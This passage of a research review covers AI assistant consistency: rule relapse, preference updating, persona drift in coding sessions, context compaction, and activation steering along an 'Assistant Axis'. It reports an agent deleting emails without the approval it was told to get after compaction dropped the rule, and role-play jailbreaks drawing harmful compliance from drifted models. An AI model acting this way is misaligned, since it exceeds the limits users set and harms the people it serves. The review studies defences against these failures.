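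In the second stage, the model writes its own records and replies for new conversations. Software keeps a turn only if the record is exactly right and the reply satisfies every current rule and follows no cancelled rule. The model then trains on the 9,920 turns that pass.

The third stage uses direct preference optimisation on 931 pairs of replies that the model produced. In about 70 per cent of the pairs, the worse reply follows a cancelled rule and the better one passes all the checks. In the rest, the worse reply breaks a current rule. This stage took 17 minutes.

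The held-out test had 300 conversations and 18 kinds of rule, six of which never appeared in training.

| Llama-3.1-8B on held-out conversations | Error-free conversations (%) | Adherence (%) | Relapse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.0 | 79.9 | 13.0 |
| Original model with compiled list of current rules | 39.0 | 87.7 | 14.8 |
| After the second stage | 32.7 | 85.3 | 24.6 |
| After the third stage | 37.0 | 83.4 | 9.4 |

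After the second stage, the model wrote exactly correct records for 92 per cent of turns when tested on the kinds of rule it had trained on, but it followed cancelled rules about twice as often as before. The third stage made it follow cancelled rules much less often without making the records any more accurate. The model had therefore already been recording cancellations correctly but failing to apply them in its replies, so a developer who checked only the records would have judged the second stage a success.

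The training data also had to teach the model when to drop rules, through examples in which following an old rule was the mistake. Preference pairs that taught only adherence to current rules raised the relapse rate to 28.4 per cent. Swapping the labels on half the original pairs left it at 24.2 per cent, so additional training alone doesn't explain the improvement from the original pairs.

The full training also reduced relapse in two other runs, though the effect was weaker. Relapse fell from 23.0 to 14.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent in a second Llama run, a difference that could be due to chance. On the held-out rules, only half of the final Llama model's records were correct, and 63 per cent of conversations still contained an error. Training also made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of single requests with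 checkable instructions, fell from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent. Averaging the trained and original weights recovered most of this loss and raised the share of error-free conversations to 41.3 per cent, but relapse went back up to 15.2 per cent.

Much of the benefit seems to depend on the written record. When the researchers had the second-stage model answer without writing a record, the share of error-free conversations fell to 24.0 per cent, below the original model's score. They did not repeat this check on the final model with changing rules, so its lower relapse rate could depend on the record it writes or come from the weights alone.

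### Why a cancelled value can still affect the answer

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) help explain how a model can have the right information and still act on the wrong information. They studied eight open-weight models on dialogues in which users look for services such as hotels and restaurants and sometimes change their requirements. The models had only the dialogue, with no separate written record.

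After a user had replaced one value with another, linear probes could still identify the old value from the activations at its original mention. Their accuracy in choosing between the old and new values was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In these transformers, a later message can't change the activations already computed for earlier tokens, so the old value stays available and the model has to infer that it no longer applies.

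To see whether the old value still mattered, the researchers blocked later tokens from reading its mention. They measured the effect on

z = log P(old value) − log P(new value)

Blocking the mention of the old value lowered z by an average of 14.7 while that value was current, and by 6.3 after the user had replaced it. The replacement therefore weakened the old value's influence without removing it. In searches where the model had used an outdated value, blocking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 for Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 per cent of errors.

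Models can also leave current requirements out of their actions. Qwen2.5-7B left 687 requirements out of its searches. In 197 of these cases, a probe indicated that the requirement was active, and the model did not prefer a wrong value when the researchers supplied the name of the field. Supplying the field name, such as "price range", and letting the model continue the search from there repaired 93 per cent of these omissions, compared with 48 per cent of those where the probe had not detected the requirement. Many omitted requirements were therefore still recoverable, but the diagnosis and the repair both involve supplying the field name, so the results don't prove that the two groups have separate causes.

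Asking for a written record worked better here than in StateWise. Averaged over five models, it raised task success from 27.2 to 32.8 per cent. The prompt listed the permitted fields, and a program turned the record directly into a search, so the search didn't depend on the model following its own notes. But only 50.3 per cent of the model's searches that were already correct stayed correct. A program that edited searches selectively, using a probe to decide which fields belonged, preserved 96.5 per cent of correct searches and raised task success to 37.1 per cent. Searches built from the true current requirements raised it only to 42.3 per cent, because the rest of the interaction could still go wrong.

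### Giving a model its earlier decision

A developer can also save a model's whole analysis, including its decision, and put it back into the context on the next turn. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight everyday dilemmas for students, written in Korean. The model had to list facts, inferences and an emotion, then choose an action and explain it. In the persistence condition, the software inserted this first answer into the context before asking again.

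The decision flip rate is the share of matched answers in which the model's second action differs from its first:

decision flip rate = number of changed actions / number of matched pairs

If the action changes in 20 of 100 pairs, the rate is 0.20. Among 19 older models that had received their first answer, the rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. Among 12 newer models, the average rate fell 82 per cent, from 0.385 with the structured prompt alone to 0.069 when the first answer was included. Six of the 12 never changed their action.

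The first answer includes the chosen action, so a model can score perfectly by copying it. Lee and Park also measured how similar the facts and inferences were across the two turns, and the results support copying as the explanation. The average similarity was 0.939 without the earlier answer and 0.943 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Supplying the answer made the decision much steadier but had almost no effect on the analysis meant to support it. But similarity was already high without the answer, so there was little room for improvement.

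Comparison with an ordinary prompt, which required no structure, weakens the result further. The newer models had a flip rate of only 0.080 with that prompt, so most of the 82 per cent reduction may have undone instability that the structured prompt introduced. The comparison is uncertain because Lee and Park label the ordinary condition as single-turn but discuss the results as though every condition had received an earlier answer. They also have patent applications pending on parts of the method.

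Copying is fine for an arbitrary choice, such as the word in a private notepad, but copying a judgement can preserve a mistake. A better test would replace the saved action with one the model had not chosen, or change a fact that should alter the decision. A model that repeated the planted action, or kept its decision despite the new fact, would be copying. Lee and Park included neither condition, and they do not claim that the steadier decisions were better.

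### Holding a preference and accepting a change of mind

Preferences are harder to update than explicit rules because users often reveal them indirectly. Suppose an assistant has learned that a user is vegetarian. "I've started eating meat again" clearly signals a change, "find a steakhouse for my boss" does not, and "that steak looks good" might. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, a system that can commit a change to the record, defer the decision when the evidence is unclear, or ignore a remark that has no lasting bearing on the preference. When it defers, it leaves the record unchanged and may ask the user to clarify.

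For each type of preference, CORE stores a probability for every possible value. Each new message gives every value an evidence score, Δ. For two values A and B, the update is

ln[b_new(A)/b_new(B)] = ln[b_old(A)/b_old(B)] + g[Δ(A) − Δ(B)]

where b is the stored probability and g, between 0 and 1, controls how far the record moves. If CORE defers or ignores the message, g is zero.

Suppose, for example, that the record gives "vegetarian" a probability of 0.8 and "eats meat" 0.2, a log ratio of about 1.39. If g were always 1, five ambiguous remarks that each favour meat by 0.3 would lower the ratio to −0.11, and the record would favour meat even though no single remark justified the change. If g is zero for those remarks, the record does not change. A clear statement that favours meat by 2 could still reverse it at once.

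Zhang and colleagues trained CORE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in two stages. They first used supervised examples to teach it to estimate preferences, judge the evidence, choose among the three actions and reply. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, to reward correct update decisions, accurate records, good replies and sensible requests for clarification.

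Their benchmark, PERSIST, has 1,200 test dialogues of about 13 turns. Each establishes a user's preferences, introduces vague or temporary remarks, and then applies pressure such as appeals to authority, urgency or friendship. CORE's replies preserved the established preference under pressure in 80.8 per cent of cases, compared with 71.9 per cent for RLPA, the strongest competing method. CORE resisted unsupported pressure in 76.4 per cent of cases, compared with 66.1 per cent for RLPA.

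A system that never updated its record could also do well at resisting pressure, so the researchers tested real changes of mind separately. When a user explicitly stated a lasting change, CORE adopted the new preference on the first turn, giving it an average probability of 0.58, which rose to 0.82 over the next two turns. When the user was tentative, CORE gave the new preference a probability of 0.43 and adopted it only after the user confirmed it. When the user made an exception for a single task, CORE kept the old preference. All three responses are correct, but the researchers tested only CORE in this way. They also used another benchmark, ALOE, to compare systems on turns where reliable evidence should have changed or confirmed a preference. CORE recorded the right value 71.7 per cent of the time and RLPA 68.8 per cent, so the gain in adaptability was much smaller than the gain under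 pressure.

CORE is also less cautious before the user has expressed a preference. When pressure came at that stage, it wrongly added unsupported evidence to the record in 20.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent when pressure came later. RLPA made the same error in 31.6 per cent of the early cases.

The update step seems to contribute to these results. A version trained to name the correct action, but without the step that revises the record, avoided unsupported commitments in 72.1 per cent of conflicting cases, compared with 82.7 per cent for the full system. As in StateWise, producing the right label did not guarantee the right behaviour.

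A trained model can therefore resist pressure and still accept a clear change of mind, at least in scripted dialogues with well-defined preferences. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may be slow to accept real changes that users express weakly. They recommend letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has stored. A user who sees "vegetarian" in the record can then change it directly, without having to persuade the model that the change is genuine.

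## Reminding a coding assistant of its role in a long session

A role such as "helpful programming assistant" is harder to record than a word limit or a diet because it includes a manner of speaking as well as a job, and developers rarely write all of it down. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that when pairs of chatbots talked to each other, Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds. Coding sessions last much longer. A coding agent, a model that works by calling tools such as a file editor and a terminal, can take thousands of steps in one session.

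*ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026 and later extended, measures how long coding sessions change the way a model talks about itself. The researchers collected 57 recorded sessions from 29 donors who had used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. They chose one session of 9,643 steps, copied it at 12 points between step 100 and step 8,800, and asked 23 models 25 questions in the copies. The questions range from "Who are you?" to "Are we friends?", but the main measure uses five about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs.

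Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scores 3 if the model says it has no personal preferences and then compares languages on practical grounds. It scores 0 if the model simply names a favourite, as in one reply that began with "Python" and praised its instant feedback loop. Since any long text might change the answers, the researchers also asked the questions after filler text of the same length and structure. The drift gap for model M at point t is the difference between the two average scores:

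Δ(t, M) = J_filler(t, M) − J_session(t, M)

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session, so its drift gap was 0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested at only one point, had the largest gap, 1.00.

The change was quite narrow. In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 on the coding questions but only 0.09 on questions such as "What is your name?". Answers to arithmetic and general knowledge questions showed almost no change. The models still described themselves as AI assistants, but they were more likely to talk as though they had tastes and experiences. The scoring counts the cautious answer as correct, though some developers would prefer one that gives an opinion.

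A gap near zero can mean that a model kept to the cautious manner or that it lacked it from the start. Llama 3.3 70B kept to it, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 and 0.93, so it was already stating preferences freely before any coding work.

All 23 models also read the same transcript, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced. For most of them, the test therefore shows how readily they pick up another model's manner, not how far they would drift in their own sessions.

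In September 2026, the researchers tested three newer models on ten of the sessions. The average gap was 0.01 for GPT-6, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.8's average gap was only 0.04 in the same kind of test two months earlier, so developers can't assume that a steady model's next version will be steady.

### An early shift that does not build up

The researchers tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps and found that drift, where it occurred, came early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth. Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at the fifth step to 0.68 at the twenty-fifth. Opus 4.1 stayed near zero throughout. The individual figures are rough because each point is based on 25 answers, but none of the models shows a long, gradual increase.

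The full set of sessions shows the same pattern. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly by the end. In most of these tests, the model saw only a fixed window of recent text, which could have hidden a gradual build-up. When the researchers supplied the whole history instead, the change from start to finish was 0.01 (95 per cent interval −0.17 to 0.18).

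The details of the session hardly mattered, since shuffling its messages or replacing it with an unrelated session produced almost the same shift. A stretch of agent work in the context seems to make the model respond in the style typical of such work, and the style then persists. If so, the state comes from the context, and almost any text of the right kind can produce it.

### What compaction keeps and what it loses

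Compaction, which summarises older turns to save space, did not clear away the acquired manner. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. In the session they used for the 23 models, however, they measured the effect 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 needed at most 25 steps to shift in the first place, so the measurement could have missed a brief reset.

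Rules fare much worse after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to delete any without the user's approval. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had left out the rule in 28 of those 30. When the rule was restated in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

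In a wider test, the compaction methods kept an average of 17 per cent of such rules. Most were more likely to keep a rule if it came late in the conversation. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90 per cent by using a small second model that read only the user's messages, copied out any rules and added the list to the summary. Like the ledgers in the previous section, the list keeps rules separate from a summary written for another purpose.

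An agent's own decisions can disappear in the same way. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Woolford and Suzuki describe a session in which an agent worked out how to make text copy cleanly from a terminal program. It stated its decision only in its private reasoning, and compaction happened before it wrote any code. The agent then told the user the approach was impossible.

The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with the default summary, and in 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word. They repeated the comparison on GPT-6.1 Terra, this time without letting the agent retrieve its old reasoning. It carried out the plan in none of 20 runs with the summary and in 14 of 20 with their method.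 All 20 summaries had described the work as a finished investigation that found no solution.

This is a single case, and the researchers built the method that performed best, but the result fits with the others. An agent can recover its manner from any recent stretch of its work, but a rule or a plan may appear only once, and if a summary omits it, the agent can't recover it.

### What a 78-token reminder does

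*ContextEcho* also tests a short reminder, inserted once as an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the probe question. The first part tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no "relational opinions about the user". The second part asks for bare one-line terminal commands and gives the example of answering a request to list files with "ls". The reminder brought nearly all 23 models close to the maximum score of 3.

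This may not be a cure, because the reminder comes close to dictating the answers. A model that has read that it has no aesthetic preferences can score 3 on "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" by repeating what it was told. When the researchers tested the parts of the reminder separately, each fixed only what it described. The identity text alone brought the probe answers to about 3 but left compliance with a terminal-command format at about 30 per cent. The example alone raised compliance to about 95 per cent but did not improve the probe answers.

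The researchers used placebos to test how much of the effect depends on the reminder's wording. One placebo had the same four-message structure but asked for bare unit conversions, such as "2000" in reply to "convert two km to meters". They compared it with the reminder on Sonnet 5, using probe questions in ten sessions and four strict formatting tasks in the 20 sessions with the largest gaps.

| Text inserted after the session | Probe score (0–3) | Formatting tasks passed (%) |
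|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 82.1 |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4 |
| 78-token reminder | 2.91 | 90.2 |
| Reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 | Not tested |

On the formatting tasks, such as producing a small data file with its fields in a fixed order, a lesson in unit conversion worked as well as reminding the model who it was. Most failures came from wrapping a correct answer in code-block markers, and any fresh example of a terse reply seems to discourage that. The gain was modest, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and had mostly faded 100 messages later. In an earlier attempt, the researchers stated each format three times with emphasis, and the model passed all 900 trials with or without a reminder. For a strict format, a developer may get more from a clearer request than from a reminder.

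On the probe questions, however, the identity text did help. The reminder beat the placebo by about 0.9 points, and the advantage lasted for at least 100 messages. Giving the instructions at the start and again just before the question did slightly better. But this used about twice as many tokens, and the second copy always sat next to the question, so the comparison is weak evidence about which effect would last longer. It does show that plain instructions are enough to restore a character.

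### Whether a character moved at all

The measured shift depends partly on which model judges the answers. When five models scored the answers from all 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judge at −0.116 scored the model as slightly more cautious after real sessions than after filler. Averaged over the five judges, the gap was 0.037, about 1 per cent of the scale.

These figures come from Sonnet 5, which shifts very little, so they don't overturn the larger results. Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.90 when Sonnet 4.6 scored 250 answers and 0.82 when GPT-5 scored the same ones. Under all five judges, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. There is better evidence that some models really change than there is for any single figure for models in general.

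The researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the activations that other researchers had linked to the default assistant character. Stronger steering moved the activations back towards the assistant end, as intended, but the probe scores got slightly worse. This result counts against treating a position on the axis as the hidden quantity that the probe score measures. However, the researchers tested only one direction at one layer, and they did not check whether steering had damaged the model's fluency or whether the reminder moves activations along this axis.

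The probe score also doesn't track other changes in behaviour, which is another reason for doubt. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the coding questions. But when asked for a one-line answer without preamble, it typically gave a reply seven to ten times as long after a real session as after filler, and it broke the format 17.5 percentage points more often. If both measures reflected whether the model had kept a single character, they should have moved together. A simpler explanation is that long coding transcripts encourage several habits, which models pick up in different proportions.

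### What drift costs, and where the old context helps

Those long replies are the clearest practical problem. A program that expects only a command may fail if the model adds an explanation, and the developer pays for the extra tokens. For the four Claude models in the first round of tests, the share of replies that followed the format fell by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though several still wrote far more than they did after filler.

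The damage depended on how tightly the request specified the output. In tests on Sonnet 4.6, requests for exactly one word or a specific piece of JSON, a standard data format, produced the same output after a real session as after filler. A request for a single line without preamble produced a reply nearly 14 times as long after the real session. A request for one sentence produced a reply of the right length, but its content drifted towards the subject of the old session. Newer models often do well on strict formats even without help.

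Clearing the context would remove the work along with the bad habits. The researchers stopped one session at 25 points where the agent was about to call a tool. At each point, they gave models either the latest part of the real session or an equally long passage from an unrelated GPT session, then compared the next call with the original agent's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real session improved the match by 0.147 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.189 for Mistral Small and 0.216 for Kimi K2.6.

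The gain came from knowing the task. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.324 when the next step continued the same kind of work and 0.024 when it didn't. These averages leave out cases where a model failed to produce a usable call. If those cases are counted as zero, the difference is still positive for all three models, but only Kimi's is statistically reliable. Even so, file paths and error messages are worth keeping, and a developer who dislikes an agent's chattiness would do better to add a short instruction than to wipe its history.

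### Where to put the role

The same reminder worked slightly better in a recent user message than in the system prompt, scoring between 0.15 and 0.43 points higher across four Claude models. The comparison is imperfect because the user-message version also included the command example. But *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar experience with brief reminders placed just before the next call to the model. The model followed them noticeably better when they were sent as user messages than as system messages.

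Reminders may help because they are recent. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention a small Llama 2 model gave to its system prompt, meaning the weight its layers put on those tokens when computing the next one. The share dropped at each new turn and then stayed roughly level within the turn. They suspected that the drop caused drift, but showed only that the two occurred together. Repeating the system prompt before user messages helped most in the later turns, but used a good deal of context.

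The system prompt is still needed once a conversation is under way. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on the chat service Discord. The software also sent it scheduled "heartbeat" messages to check for pending tasks. Once, when the user said hello, the agent replied that Paul was someone else and that it had no direct access to Discord.

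The failure came from the software, which added the description of Paul to the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. A resumed session kept the full earlier conversation but lost the part of the system prompt that told the model to be Paul, along with the instructions for heartbeats and for Discord. The long run of automated messages had seemed the likely cause, but when the persona stayed in the system prompt, the agent never failed in 46 tests, including a replay of the original conversation.

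Fraile Navarro then recreated both conditions with between one and 15 heartbeats. None of the 20 sessions that received the persona on every turn failed. Of the 40 that received it only on the first turn, 37 failed, including all ten with a single heartbeat, so the number of heartbeats made little difference. Putting the persona back in the system prompt fixed the problem in all ten sessions where it was tried.

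The conversation could keep the agent in its role for a while without the persona. When a conversation full of references to Paul came before the first turn without the persona, the agent showed no confusion about its identity in 20 sessions. A heartbeat gives the model much less information about its role. It is also automated, unlike a human conversation, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters.

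Agents that went back to chatting normally had usually not recovered their persona. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user pointed out that they were talking on Discord. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had resumed in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the system prompt. These counts use a revised method of classifying answers, but the original method gave similar results, with none of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, dropping Paul's name from the greeting removed every visible sign of confusion, but all ten agents still said they were Claude when asked.

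This could be a default character replacing Paul. A model that gave more weight to its current system prompt than to an old conversation would also behave this way, and with the persona gone, "I'm Claude" is a reasonable answer. The experiment covers one model in one software setup and can't show which explanation is right.

This doesn't conflict with the advantage of recent user messages, since Fraile Navarro compared the system prompt with old conversation, and nobody had just reminded the agent of its role. On this evidence, it is safest for developers to send the role in the system prompt with every request, and to add a short reminder near the end of the request where a particular manner or format matters. It is easy to drop part of the system prompt without noticing. In a logged test session, it shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation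 itself looked complete.

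## Measuring and limiting drift from the assistant character inside the network

When Fraile Navarro's agent lost its persona, it may have fallen back on the helpful assistant that most chat models play by default. Developers train this character into a model after its initial training on text, so it appears even without a system prompt, but models can still drift away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that shows how far a model has drifted from its default character, then tried to limit this drift. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta).

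### How the axis is built

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question, for example, was about people who take credit for others' work. They also asked the questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", to collect the default assistant's responses.

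Another language model judged how fully each response took on its role. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the responses that fully played it. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average for the default assistant − average of the role averages

Suppose a toy network has only two activation numbers. The default assistant's activations average (5, 3) and the roles' average (1, 0), so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a direction v = (0.8, 0.6). To find a reply's projection, its position along this direction, multiply each of its activation numbers by the matching number in v and add the results. The assistant's average projects to 5.8 and the roles' average to 0.8. Replies with activations (2, 1) and (−1, 5) both project to 2.2, nearer the roles' average, although their activations are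 very different.

The Assistant Axis reflects a real pattern in how the roles vary. The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on the role averages to find the direction along which they vary most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the reviewers and consultants. The direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

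The direction is also reproducible. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published direction.

### Which conversations move a model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional support and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. This happened in all three models tested, no matter which of the three other models played the user.

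The messages that kept a model near the assistant end were mostly requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits. The model moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

As in the coding sessions, drift seems to depend more on the kind of text in the context than on the length of the conversation, so it may not build steadily. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, and the projection dropped. A run of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request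 in half of the reruns. A conversation can still escalate, because users respond to what the model has just written.

The projection averages activations over the reply's tokens, so it partly reflects the reply's wording. Testing whether the projection of one reply predicts the model's next reply avoids much of this problem. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, each in a separate copy of the exchange. The further the opening reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful response rates. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the model complied more often as the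 demon.

Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, so the projection identifies safe states better than dangerous ones. But all these opening exchanges used assigned roles, and drift that arises naturally could carry a different risk.

### What steering shows about cause

Steering gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Lu and colleagues assigned the models jobs that they would normally accept while still describing themselves as AI. Without steering, when Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

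Steering towards the assistant end made models considerably less likely to give harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested told the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the requests alone. Steering lowered the rate mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless, though some also refused slightly more often.

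Yoo and colleagues found the same effect with another role-play jailbreak, translated into nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear, useful help with 51.1 per cent of harmful requests. The rate fell to 22.9 per cent when they steered it towards the assistant end and rose to 57.7 per cent when they steered it away.

These experiments show that moving activations along the axis can change which character the model plays and how safely it behaves, but not that every change in character works through it. As a counterexample, steering Qwen in *ContextEcho* failed to restore the assistant's manner.

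Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from assistant-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma and Llama. When completing "My job is to", the steered models were more likely to describe supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. Assistant training may therefore build on helpful human characters that the model has already learned from text.

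### Capping the activations

Steering adds the same push to every token, even when the model is already behaving as intended. Activation capping pushes only when the projection falls below a threshold, τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. In the toy network with τ = 5, the reply at (2, 1) projects to 2.2, which is 2.8 below τ. Adding 2.8 times (0.8, 0.6) moves it to (4.24, 2.68). The reply at (−1, 5) would move to (1.24, 6.68). Both would then project to 5, but they would remain as far apart as before.

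To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses, some from role-play and some from the default assistant. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is also close to the default assistant's average projection, so they presumably counted percentiles from the assistant end. At this setting, capping affects extreme cases and also nudges ordinary assistant replies whose projections fall a little below average.

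Capping only one layer did too little, so the researchers also compared blocks of layers. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers reported capping results only for these two models.

With these settings, capping cut harmful responses to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, gives a figure of roughly 50 per cent in its summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. A 60 per cent reduction would still leave harmful responses to between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks, based on how often they worked without capping. The researchers chose the threshold and layers by comparing scores on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

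They then replayed a few longer conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama, and its replies grew unsafe as its projection fell. Given the same user messages with capping on, Llama recognised the distress and encouraged the user to seek support from other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from reinforcing a user's delusions. These are individual examples, and because the user's messages were fixed, they can't show how a real person would have responded to the safer replies. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to handle someone at risk.

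A separate experiment supports intervening only when needed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Constant steering and two methods that acted only on tokens below a threshold recovered much of the intended behaviour, but constant steering damaged general capabilities the most and led to much more repetition in conversations of five to ten turns. The experiment used different directions and formulas from Lu and colleagues', so it supports using a threshold but is not evidence for the Assistant Axis itself.

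### What a single direction leaves out

In the toy example, two very different replies had the same projection, and something similar seems to happen with real characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the default assistant in the small model Gemma 3 4B with four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The comparison used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

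The characters kept many of the assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and every character, including the dog. The teacher was closest to the assistant in tone and subject matter, but the features tied to the assistant's identity and typical behaviour were strongest in the robot. A single projection therefore can't capture both kinds of similarity.

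Danilov and colleagues also found features that seem to separate speaking as a character from merely describing one. One was active in 4.3 per cent of the default assistant's samples, but in 23 per cent of those where the user expressed stress. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations cause drift. Gemma switched immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B changed over several turns.

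The axis also varies by language. Yoo and colleagues built a separate one for Qwen in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Random variation can't easily explain the Swahili result, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886. Without role-playing, the average activations in all 30 other languages fell below the threshold set for English. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, even if the model had not drifted. The researchers used machine translations that nobody had checked by hand, which could have affected some of the differences.

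The meaning of a direction may also change within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. During a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probe's readings reversed for questions on that subject but stayed mostly the same for general science questions. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Their probes tested factuality and ethics, not character, but Lu and colleagues relied on a fixed axis across conversations including some about AI consciousness.

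The evidence for the Assistant Axis comes from open-weight models, because the method needs access to activations. Lu and colleagues used models without reasoning training and turned off Qwen's thinking mode. They acknowledge that part of the assistant's character may be encoded in the weights in a way that a single direction in the activations doesn't capture.

### Holding a trait steady during fine-tuning

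Capping does not change a model's weights, so the model can drift as before if the developer switches capping off. Character training tries to build a steadier character into the weights, but fine-tuning can also give a model unwanted traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to prevent this, and *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) later tested it in detail.

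A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as malice or sycophancy. To build it, researchers prompt a model to answer questions once with the trait and once with its opposite, then subtract the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. Preventative steering adds this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

h̃ = h + εv

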